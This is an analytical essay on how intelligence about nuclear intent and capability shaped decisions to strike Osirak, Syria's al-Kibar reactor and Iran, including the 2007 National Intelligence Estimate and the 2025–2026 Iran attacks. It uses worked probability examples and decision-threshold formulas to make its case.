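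The secret programme concentrated on enriching uranium, which does not need a reactor. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the work before then.

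*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources, which suggest that the 1981 raid had mixed effects. It set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

The second of these effects supports Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid, which Reiter considers the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 and attributes this mainly to the switch from plutonium to uranium, which brought engineering and supply problems that Iraq never solved. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. He adds that Iraq went on buying sensitive equipment abroad, including West German centrifuge technology, and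 that in 1991 its scientists had still not solved the design of the bomb itself, a problem that would have delayed them with either material.

That last point is a strong objection to the claim that the raid kept a nuclear weapon out of the Gulf War. Reiter's confidence in the inspectors is easier to attack, since they failed to find the huge secret programme Iraq ran through the 1980s. Saddam might have turned to secret sites anyway once he saw that he could not cheat at Osirak. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the raid made it happen sooner. Hiding work at an undeclared site is also much easier than stealing plutonium from a reactor staffed by French engineers.

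On the evidence so far, the Osirak raid probably did not prevent an Iraqi bomb by 1991, and it may have brought a later bomb closer. Such attacks can leave the attacker with a false sense of security, according to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. Iraq's hidden programme surprised US analysts in 1991, and in 2002 they feared being surprised again.

Braut-Hegghammer's finding also changes the calculation of the action threshold. The earlier formula assumed that force either averts the feared loss or leaves it unchanged. An attack may also turn a harmless target into a dangerous one. Let *q* be the chance of that. The attack then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, as before, but adds (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*. It is worthwhile only if

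*C* < *peL* − (1 − *p*)*qL*

and solving for *p* gives a new threshold:

*p\** = (*C*/*L* + *q*) / (*e* + *q*)

The hypothetical air raid in the section on the one percent doctrine killed 500 people, had an even chance of averting a million deaths, and had a threshold of 0.1%. The threshold rises to 17% if the raid has a 10% chance of provoking a harmless target into becoming a real threat, and to 38% if that chance is 30%. A raid that kills few people can therefore need fairly strong evidence, because most of the danger lies in the target's response.

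### Al-Kibar: high confidence and low confidence

The Syrian reactor stood near the Euphrates at a place that US officials called al-Kibar and the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), US intelligence officials had signs of dealings between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists going back to about 1997. In 2005 they learned that the two countries had a project somewhere in eastern Syria, and satellite images then showed a large building with no obvious purpose. Syria had disguised the building's shape with thin walls and a false roof.

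In the spring of 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts checked that the windows, doors and ducts matched those in the satellite images. The interior shots showed a reactor vessel, with tubes for fuel and control rods arranged like those at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium. Pipes ran from the river to supply cooling water.

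The evidence on the Syrian reactor was much better than the trucks and the single informant in the 2003 Iraq case, because analysts could see the reactor itself and compare different kinds of evidence.

The officials also reported their confidence in each judgment separately, which they described as a lesson from earlier experience:

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main grounds |
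|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs that matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High | Contacts over a decade |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | Similar design; cargo and personnel traced to the area |
| The reactor was part of a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use |

The officials reached the last judgment by elimination. The building had no power lines or switching equipment, so it could not supply electricity. They also thought it would make a poor research reactor, but were less specific about why, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted. That left making plutonium for weapons, the only purpose they thought worth the expense and political risk to Syria.

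But a weapons programme also needs fuel for the reactor, a reprocessing plant and a bomb design, and the agencies had found none of these. A reporter objected that the project made no sense without reprocessing, and an official agreed, though he did not conclude that the reactor was harmless. Another official said of their confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons, "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence."

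The agencies thought a weapons programme was likely, but they based this on reasoning rather than direct observation. On the same day, the administration said in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Both descriptions were fair, but a reader of the press statement alone would not have learned how little direct evidence there was about the reactor's purpose, which was the most important question.

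### Why Bush declined and Israel did not

The Bush administration considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it began operating. In his memoirs, Bush wrote that he refused to bomb it because of the gap in the evidence. He had told Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies were prepared to say that it had a weapons programme. That standard was far higher than the one Cheney had proposed in 2001.

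US officials described a rich exchange of intelligence with partners, so Israel had access to much of the same evidence. But it regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as an "existential threat", and it attacked on 6 September 2007. The officials said Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light".

Israel and the United States could agree about the reactor and still disagree about attacking it. Israel, a small country next to Syria, had more to lose if the reactor survived. The United States had well over 100,000 troops in neighboring Iraq, where Syria could have made trouble for them, and had recently fought a war over weapons that did not exist. Given the same estimate, Israel could defensibly set a lower threshold for attacking than the United States did.

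Syria finished the visible work on the cooling system in early August. US agencies thought the reactor could start at any moment, though it would more likely need weeks or months of testing first. As at Osirak, an attacker who wanted to avoid spreading radioactive material had to strike before the reactor started. Syria was still far from a bomb, because a reactor of that size would need roughly a year of operation to produce enough plutonium for one weapon, and Syria would then have had to extract it. Diplomacy would therefore have had longer to work than an attacker had to bomb the reactor safely.

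### What the IAEA could establish afterwards

Syria denied that the building was nuclear. Within seven weeks of the raid, it had removed equipment from the ruins, blown up what remained and buried the debris. The U.S. government kept silent until April 2008 because, officials said, public confirmation might have pushed Syria to retaliate.

IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli missiles. The inspectors thought this explanation improbable because of the shape and distribution of the particles. They also found that the river pumps had not been connected to the water treatment plant that Syria said they served. Syria then refused further access.

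Three years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it. In a footnote, the agency says that absolute proof that a state has kept or broken its agreement is impossible, so it draws "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. Yukiya Amano, its director general, said it had obtained "enough information to draw a conclusion" even though Syria had not cooperated, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*.

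The agency did not say what the reactor was for and could not assess three other sites allegedly connected to it. It also regretted that it had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

The question reopened after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His successors let inspectors in, and in September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction. Assad's government had also failed to declare a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The inspectors accounted for about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

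So one of the pieces missing in 2007, fuel for the reactor, did exist, and Syria would hardly have made it for a building it did not intend to run. The list of undeclared facilities did not include a reprocessing plant. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said that a reactor of this type was very efficient at producing weapons material, but that the intentions of the authorities at the time "cannot be judged", according to The Straits Times' *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*. Nineteen years after the raid, the high-confidence judgment had proved correct, but the low-confidence one was still unproved.

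### What a strike does to the evidence

Whether either raid was needed depends on what Saddam or Assad would have done with a working reactor, which historians can only reconstruct. Reiter does this for Osirak by asking how much plutonium the reactor could have made, whether anyone would have noticed, and what France would then have done. Reactor specifications and the testimony of Iraqi scientists can answer parts of this, but the conclusion still depends on a forecast of how several governments would have behaved.

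The purpose of the Osirak project remains in dispute. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Another scientist, Imad Khadduri, says the weapons programme began only after the raid. Reiter thinks this claim goes too far, but Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar conclusion.

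Iraq's actions after 1981 can't settle whether Israel was right to bomb Osirak, because the raid gave Saddam a new reason to want a bomb. To use invented numbers, suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a leader already wants a bomb. If he does, there is a 90% chance that he will be running a secret weapons programme some years later. If he doesn't, and nobody attacks him, the chance is only 5%. Finding a secret programme would then raise the probability that he had wanted a bomb all along from 50% to 95%. But if an attack makes 60% of previously uninterested leaders start one, the same discovery raises it only to 60%. The Iraqi programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 is therefore much weaker evidence that Israel was right in 1981 than it first appears.

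Syria's cover-up has a similar weakness as evidence. It was a good reason to believe the site had held a reactor, but a poor one to believe Syria planned to build a bomb. One of the US officials remarked that the demolition and secrecy certainly did not weaken the case for a "nefarious" purpose. That is true, but a government that had broken its agreement by building an undeclared reactor had reason to hide the remains whatever it had planned to do with the plutonium.

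Supporters of the 2007 raid can reply that Syria never acquired a weapon, and that a reactor would have been a serious danger when Islamic State overran the area in 2014. But Syria would also have had no weapon without the raid if Assad had never managed to reprocess any plutonium. Keeping a reactor out of Islamic State's hands was a real benefit, though nobody could have foreseen it in 2007. A leader who orders a strike can claim success whether or not the threat was real, and so has little to fear from being wrong.

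Some of the lost evidence could have been preserved. The United States had its photographs in the spring of 2007, months before the attack, and could have given them to the IAEA, which might then have demanded access. Other governments would have learned a good deal from either an inspection or a Syrian refusal. But a demand for access would have warned Syria, which might have rushed to load the fuel. Once the reactor was running, an attack would have been much more dangerous. That risk was serious if the fuel rods already existed by then. Even a full inspection would mainly have confirmed what intelligence agencies already knew with high confidence, that the building was a reactor. To learn what it was for, inspectors would have had to find the rest of a weapons programme or establish that there was none.

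## Iran 2007: a reversed estimate of intent

On 3 December 2007 the US government published the key judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. In the first, the intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. In 2005 they had stated with the same confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They had reversed their view of Iran's intent, although their view of what it could build had barely changed. The Bush administration was then pressing for tougher sanctions on Iran, and some members of Congress feared that it was preparing for war.

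### The two estimates compared

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors spent 2003 uncovering years of hidden nuclear work. That October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. It resumed enrichment in January 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions before the end of the year.

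The agencies printed a comparison of the two estimates with the 2007 text, which Treverton reproduces in his CIA study. In outline, with confidence levels in brackets:

| | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's aim | "Determined to develop nuclear weapons", though not immovable (high) | At a minimum, keeping the option open (moderate to high); not known whether it now intends to develop weapons |
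| Weapons programme | No separate judgment | Halted in autumn 2003 (high); not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate) |
| Enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon | Possible by the end of the decade if progress sped up | Probably possible between 2010 and 2015; late 2009 at the earliest, but very unlikely (moderate) |

Goodman and Bowen (2008) conclude in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* that the forecast of when Iran could make the material was essentially the same in both years.

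The agencies had also become more certain that Iran had once had a secret weapons programme, which Iran denied. They now had high confidence that military organisations had worked on a bomb under government direction until 2003. However, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the entire programme had stopped.

### What the footnote left out

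In a footnote to the first sentence, the analysts defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building the weapon, known as weaponisation, plus any covert work on converting and enriching uranium. They excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared to the IAEA. They could therefore write that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" even though it was installing thousands of centrifuges at Natanz.

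The definition had some logic. Warhead work is much better evidence that a state wants a bomb than declared enrichment is, because enrichment can serve power stations and warheads have no civil use. The analysts also thought that Iran would probably make bomb-grade uranium in secret plants rather than at Natanz.

Making the fissile material takes longer than making the device. Proliferation analysts generally assume that a state can finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material, according to *Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni 2007). In 1945, American scientists were so sure of their uranium bomb's design that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a test. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, called the production of highly enriched uranium the "pacing element" of Iran's programme. The published judgments never explained this, as Treverton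 points out.

Enriching uranium for civil reactors also completes much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are fissile uranium-235. To make reactor fuel in which 4% of the atoms are fissile, a plant must remove 825 of the other atoms, leaving those 7 in a group of 175. To reach the 90% typical of bombs, it needs to remove only about 167 more. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, and reaching 4% accounts for about 143 of them, or three-quarters. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel therefore has a short breakout time, which is the time it would need to make enough bomb-grade material for one weapon after deciding to do so.

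### From the June draft to the November estimate

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its view of Iran, and Congress then required an estimate by law. The Iraq failure had led to stricter drafting rules, and the analysts stated that they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons.

Even so, the draft that reached Fingar in June 2007 essentially confirmed the 2005 judgments. In July he repeated to a House committee that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Fingar (2008), in *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*, a speech in San Francisco, says that a great deal of new information then arrived from several sources. Press reports at the time mentioned intercepted calls between Iranian military commanders, as well as the journal of someone who helped manage the programme.

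The team restarted its analysis, checking the old and new evidence against each other. Where they conflicted, it had to decide which to believe, and it called in specialists from the weapons laboratories. After a couple of months it realised that a central judgment might change, and officials warned a few people in the administration and Congress.

Iranian officers could have staged their conversations if they knew that Americans were listening. Fingar told the journalist Greg Bruno in an interview, *Fingar: Iran Nuclear Assessment Strong, Framing Of Argument Wasn't*, that three teams ran separate counterintelligence checks and all concluded that the material was genuine. The analysts also worked through almost a dozen other explanations of the evidence and put them in an annex. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, spent several afternoons making the two leading officials defend their conclusion.

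The checks took time that the team could have spent on Iran's motives. Fingar later told the journalist Gareth Porter, who published the account in *Middle East Policy*, that the new information should have prompted "a real deep rethink of intentions". That rethink didn't happen because the director of national intelligence had promised Congress the estimate by a fixed date, and another delay might have looked like a cover-up.

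The heads of the agencies met on 27 November and first decided that none of the text would be made public. They then put the halt in the opening sentence, followed immediately by the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open. They thought the change was the most important news, and the new rules called for highlighting changed judgments. They were writing for senior officials who already knew that enrichment had not stopped.

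### The release

Analysts briefed President Bush on 28 November, and over the following weekend he decided to publish the key judgments after all. Fingar thought honesty required the United States to announce the change because it had used the 2005 judgment to win foreign support. Bush and Vice President Cheney also expected a leak.

By then the text was almost impossible to improve. In 2002 the public paper on Iraq had omitted doubts that were in the classified estimate, and nobody wanted to repeat that. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, told Treverton that he could not rewrite the judgments because Congress would compare the two versions and accuse the White House of manipulation. Hadley began his press briefing with Iran's secret programme, but reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years.

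President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the estimate a "great victory" for Iran. Bush complained that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. If he was right, the estimate relieved the kind of pressure that the agencies believed had made Iran stop. The Security Council still adopted a third round of sanctions in March 2008, with 14 votes in favour and Indonesia abstaining, and a much tougher round in 2010. Russia and China had already resisted strong measures before December 2007, so nobody can say how much of the delay the estimate caused.

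The estimate had a greater effect on the case for a strike. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could hardly explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. Goodman and Bowen went too far in thinking that the estimate removed "any grounds" for military action for the foreseeable future, because Natanz, the main worry, was still running. The new judgment did weaken the claim that only force would stop Iran, since the agencies now thought that Iran had given up part of the work under international pressure. Fingar later said, in a lecture quoted in Emptywheel's *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* (2009), that the estimate was meant to tell policymakers that they had little time but did have a non-military option.

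### The critics and the replies

Most critics accepted that Iran had stopped some work in 2003, but objected that the estimate's opening sentence made that work sound like the part that mattered. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, argued in a Washington Post column, *Misreading the Iran Report*, that Iran had suspended only the building of warheads, while its enrichment had sped up since 2006. James Schlesinger, a former head of both the CIA and the Energy Department, wrote that the estimate's definition of a weapons program left out the main cause of international alarm. Fingar replied that the 140-page classified estimate dealt at length with enrichment and missiles. But he conceded that if he had expected the summary to be released, he would have framed it differently and told readers that a bomb requires fissile material.

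John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, argued that the agencies had exceeded their role if they meant the first sentence to restrain the president, and had been negligent if they did not foresee its effect. He suspected bias, and blamed former State Department officials who he said had long held benign views of Iran. The charge of negligence has some force, and Treverton finds it hard to believe that nobody anticipated the reaction. The charge of bias fits the evidence less well, because the same process had produced a draft confirming the harsher view in June, before the intelligence changed.

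*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), a list of objections from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also warns of possible deception. An unnamed British official suspected that Iranians had lied on telephones they knew were tapped. This is possible, but such a lie would have undermined Iran's claim that it had never had a weapons programme. Conversations about stopping one gave the Americans their best evidence that Iran had been lying to inspectors.

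Critics also disputed why Iran had stopped. The agencies had high confidence that it did so mainly because of "international scrutiny and pressure" after its secret work was exposed. Kissinger thought it more plausible that Iran feared invasion, with American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. Goodman and Bowen add European and Japanese economic pressure, and the fall of Saddam Hussein, whose weapons had prompted Iran to restart its programme in the 1980s. These explanations imply different forecasts. If Iran stopped because it feared invasion, it might start again once the Americans were tied down in Iraq, as they were by 2005. If it stopped because Saddam had fallen, it no longer had a reason to start again. If it stopped because its work had been exposed, it might wait until it could hide the work better. Fingar regretted that his team had not had time to ask whether the halt was related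 to Saddam.

Kissinger, like the Heritage Foundation, also complained that the analysts had strayed into policy by suggesting that pressure and incentives might prolong the halt. The complaint is only partly right. A leader considering an attack needs analysts to forecast whether anything short of force would change the rival's behavior. But analysts who assess how Iran would respond to diplomacy should also assess how it would respond to military threats, which the published judgments did not discuss directly.

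Israeli officials disagreed with the estimate about whether the halt had lasted. Ehud Barak, by then defence minister, accepted that Iran had apparently stopped its weapons programme in 2003 but thought it had since resumed. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2007) explained that Israel, as the most likely target, relies on worst-case analysis and focuses on capability because it can only guess at intentions. On this approach, Iran would count as a nuclear weapons state once it could produce enough material for a bomb.

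As with the Syrian reactor, Israel's greater exposure could justify a lower threshold for attacking, but it did not make the threat more probable. Worst-case analysis raises the estimated probability of a threat because the possible loss is large. A leader who then also lowers the threshold for attacking counts that loss twice.

### Porter's charge against the earlier estimates

Bolton and Kissinger considered the 2007 estimate too generous to Iran. Porter argues that the 2001 and 2005 estimates were the real failure, because they reversed the burden of proof as the Iraq estimate had done.

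His main source is Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Middle East. Pillar said that the 2001 conclusion about Iran's intentions was "a matter of inference, not direct evidence". He and other regional specialists thought Iran was hedging by acquiring the ability to build a bomb while putting off the decision to build one. The CIA's weapons specialists, who dominated the drafting, were uninterested in this view, and some would tell Pillar that the Iranians had "already decided".

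Porter traces the habit to the early 1990s, when intelligence agencies intercepted orders from an Iranian university for magnets, vacuum equipment and other goods usable in enrichment. The orders carried the telex number of a research centre with military ties, so analysts took them as evidence of a military programme. Years later, Iran gave records to the IAEA showing that university departments had wanted the equipment, and inspectors found it in use in those departments.

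The record supports Porter on this narrower point. If the 2007 estimate was right, Iran's weapons work had already stopped when the agencies said in 2005, with high confidence, that Iran was "currently" determined to build a bomb. Fingar told Porter that earlier estimates had almost become "sacred texts" that nobody reopened. The 2007 reversal would have been far less startling if the agencies had expressed less confidence in 2005.

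Porter doubts that Iran had a weapons programme even before 2003. He believes that documents said to come from an Iranian laptop, which strongly influenced the 2005 estimate, were forgeries supplied by an exiled opposition group. He also points out that officials described the new sources of 2007 in unusual detail but never disclosed what those sources had said. Evidence that later became public makes this part of his case hard to sustain.

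### What inspectors and a stolen archive added

In November 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device under a structured programme, known as the Amad Plan, until senior officials ordered a halt in late 2003. It added that some of the activity might have continued. The report drew on the agency's own inquiries and information from more than ten governments. In December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal Iran had agreed to that summer, the agency gave its final assessment. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. The work had not advanced beyond studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills.

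In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of the programme's records. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, presented them that April as proof that Iran had lied. The White House announced that Iran "has" a secret weapons programme, then changed the verb to "had" and blamed a clerical error. Iran called the records fakes, but IAEA inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites mentioned in them.

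The papers show that before 2003 Iran planned to build five warheads, which is very clear evidence of intent. They also show officials in 2003 discussing how to continue parts of the work, some openly as ordinary research and some in secret. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were therefore right to doubt that all the work had stopped. But the archive did not overturn the judgment that the organised effort to build a bomb had ended. Researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center examined some of the documents and concluded that these did not settle what plans, if any, Iran had had since.

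US agencies also kept to their view. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons, but that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to do so. Fingar has since written that newer information confirmed the main findings several times (*2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar, 2021). He is defending his own work, but the IAEA's conclusions do not contradict him on the main point.

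### Why intent is harder to estimate than capability

Estimates of Iran's capability went out of date slowly, because Iran needed time to add thousands of centrifuges and inspectors could count them, but its leaders could decide to build a bomb in one meeting. In 2007 the analysts noted that only a political decision by Iran would plausibly keep it from eventually getting nuclear weapons, and that any such decision was "inherently reversible". They also warned that their ten-year time frame was better suited to forecasting capabilities than intentions. Kissinger and others asked how soon the agencies would notice if Iran resumed work on warheads, since the agencies had taken nearly four years to discover that it had stopped.

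Few people take part in such a decision, so there are few sources to recruit. Squassoni adds that American intelligence collection mostly targets capabilities, which are easier to observe. Weapons design also needs far less space and equipment than enrichment, so finding no design work is weak evidence that none is under way.

Treverton distinguishes between puzzles, which have an answer that somebody knows, and mysteries, which depend on things that have not happened yet. In 2007, whether Iranian engineers were designing a warhead was a puzzle, but whether Iran would build a bomb if it could was a mystery that perhaps even its leaders could not have resolved. Outsiders can misjudge even a settled policy when they reason about what a sensible government would do. In September 1962 US analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never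 taken such a risk, but the first missiles had already arrived.

The finding that Iran stopped warhead work in 2003 revealed less about its intentions than the headlines implied, because governments with different aims might all have stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 50% chance that Iran is determined to get a bomb, a 40% chance that it is hedging and a 10% chance that it has given up. Suppose also that a hedging government would halt warhead work 80% of the time and one that had given up would always do so. The analyst's revised odds then depend on how often a determined government would halt, which is unsettled.

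| Iran's aim | Before news of the halt | If a determined government halts 30% of the time | If it halts 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 50% | 26% | 49% |
| Hedging | 40% | 56% | 39% |
| Given up | 10% | 18% | 12% |

Kissinger suspected that Iran would perfect enrichment under a civilian label and build the warhead last. A government following that plan would probably have stopped warhead work anyway, so on his theory news of the halt would hardly change the estimate of its intent. The news should be much more reassuring to someone who thinks a government determined to get the bomb would have kept working on the warhead. The intercepted calls could establish that Iran had stopped, but they could not settle which assumption was right unless the speakers also discussed the reasons for stopping.

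### Hadley's proposal

Drawing on the episode, Hadley suggested to Treverton that the agencies should tie each uncertainty to its consequences for the United States, perhaps with a pie chart. The pie would represent everything the government wanted to know about an issue. Each slice would be sized by the importance of the question and filled in to show how much the agencies knew. For Iran in 2007, weaponisation would have been a significant slice, largely filled in, and enrichment a larger one with more of it blank. Readers could have seen immediately that the good news concerned the less important question.

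The idea fits the arithmetic of the action threshold, but American agencies usually lead their estimates with the most likely answer and treat unlikely but serious outcomes as side issues. Treverton cites Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's review of 379 declassified estimates, which found only one exception, a 1990 estimate on the Soviet Union. It set out four scenarios for the coming year on a single page, each with a rough probability and about the same amount of explanation.

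Deciding how large the slices should be is difficult. If analysts do it, they have to judge what matters to the United States, a policy judgment of the kind Kissinger wanted them to avoid. If the White House does it, a president who wants a war could enlarge the slices that look most alarming. A workable compromise would be to set the sizes when the terms of reference are written, before anyone knows what the evidence will show. Congress could then see whether they changed later. For Iran, the largest slice might well have been whether its leaders would ever order a bomb, and the agencies wrote in 2007 that they did not know.

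## Iran 2025 and 2026: two attacks and the estimates behind them

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, US intelligence agencies still held the view they had made public in 2007, that Iran had stopped designing a bomb in 2003. But after President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran abandoned the deal's limits step by step, and by 2025 it had enriched hundreds of kilograms of uranium to 60%. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025. On 28 February 2026 the two allies attacked again and began a much longer war, which Trump justified by citing an "imminent threat".

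### What each side believed in June 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, according to testimony quoted by Jewish Insider. She also warned that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public, which probably emboldened those who wanted them, and that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, contrasted her testimony with the agencies' 2024 wording, that Iran had done things that "better position it to produce a nuclear device". The two statements are compatible if Iran was hedging.

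The agencies thought Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months if it tried, according to anonymous sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* (May 2026). In June 2025 other officials told reporters that Iran was up to three years from a weapon it could deliver to a target, which is harder than making one that explodes.

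The IAEA had the best information on Iran's uranium. Its inspectors went to Iranian sites almost daily, according to the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), and it calculated that Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 42 kg of this material, as enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten bombs after further enrichment. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The board cited Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared places, in text reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

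Israel claimed to have that proof. On the day of the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Israel published little of its evidence, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had failed to convince American officials.

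| | Capability | Decision to build |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Record uranium stock; a weapon in three to six months if Iran tried | None |
| IAEA | 440.9 kg at 60%, enough for about ten bombs | Breach of inspection duties, but no proof of a weapons effort |
| Israel | Material for nine bombs; a weapon within months or a year | Secret work on weapons under way |

The American and Israeli governments barely disagreed about Iran's capability, and Netanyahu's estimate of the time Iran needed was if anything longer than the American one. They disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Trump sided with Israel. When a reporter reminded him of Gabbard's testimony, he said that he didn't care what she had said and that Iran was very close to a bomb. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could have a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to assemble one. This was more alarming in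 tone, but she still did not say that Iran had made that decision.

Trump said he bombed three Iranian sites to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Justifying an attack on those grounds requires only the judgment that Iran could not be allowed to have that capacity, not a finding about its intent. Israel's case relied more on the claim that Iran was secretly working on weapons, but Israel also cited an opportunity to strike. Israeli raids had weakened Iran's air defences the year before, and Israel had battered Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to deter such an attack.

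### Three to six months, then nine to twelve

Trump announced that the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the setback at only months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Both assessments could be right, because Iran could make one bomb without rebuilding the whole programme. By the formula used earlier, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of separative work from natural uranium and fewer than five from uranium already at 60%. For its 60% uranium, Iran had therefore done about 98% of the enrichment work before the bombing.

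US agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, according to Ynet's sources, roughly six months more than before the attack. In May 2026, after two months of a war that Trump had launched partly to stop an Iranian bomb, the estimate had not changed. American aircraft had mostly struck leaders, conventional forces and arms factories. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

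The figure may understate the damage. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, the former inspector, thinks their deaths have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran is less able to protect a rush to a bomb now that it has lost its air defences. The sources described a broad consensus among the agencies but said that some assessments fall outside it.

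An estimate such as "nine months" is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after its leaders gave the order, so it could remain true for twenty years. Politicians often treat it as a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) opens with Trump's remark at a memorial event in September 2026 that Iran had been "very close" to a nuclear weapon. On the American estimate, Iran was close in the sense that it had the means to build one if its leaders chose to.

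### The "imminent threat" of February 2026

Officials gave several accounts of the threat that made the second attack necessary, and each needs different evidence.

| Claimed threat | Who claimed it | What the record held |
|---|---|---|
| Iran was close to a nuclear weapon | The White House, 1 March | No effort to rebuild enrichment; nine to twelve months to a weapon if Iran tried |
| Iran was about to attack first | Press secretary Karoline Leavitt, 17 March | Pentagon briefers reported no intelligence of such a plan |
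| Iran would hit US forces once Israel attacked | Rubio, 2 March | The agencies expected retaliation, but only if someone attacked Iran |
| Iranian missiles could reach the United States | Ratcliffe, 18 March | Iran could begin to develop a usable one before 2035, if it chose to |

Reports in January 2026 described little renewed enrichment since the June bombing. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Pentagon officials briefed congressional staff in private. People familiar with the meeting told reporters that the officials had no intelligence of an Iranian plan to strike American forces first. Anonymous accounts of a private briefing are not the best evidence, and the officials could have missed a plan. But White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt wrote that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran was going to attack first, and the White House did not publish that evidence.

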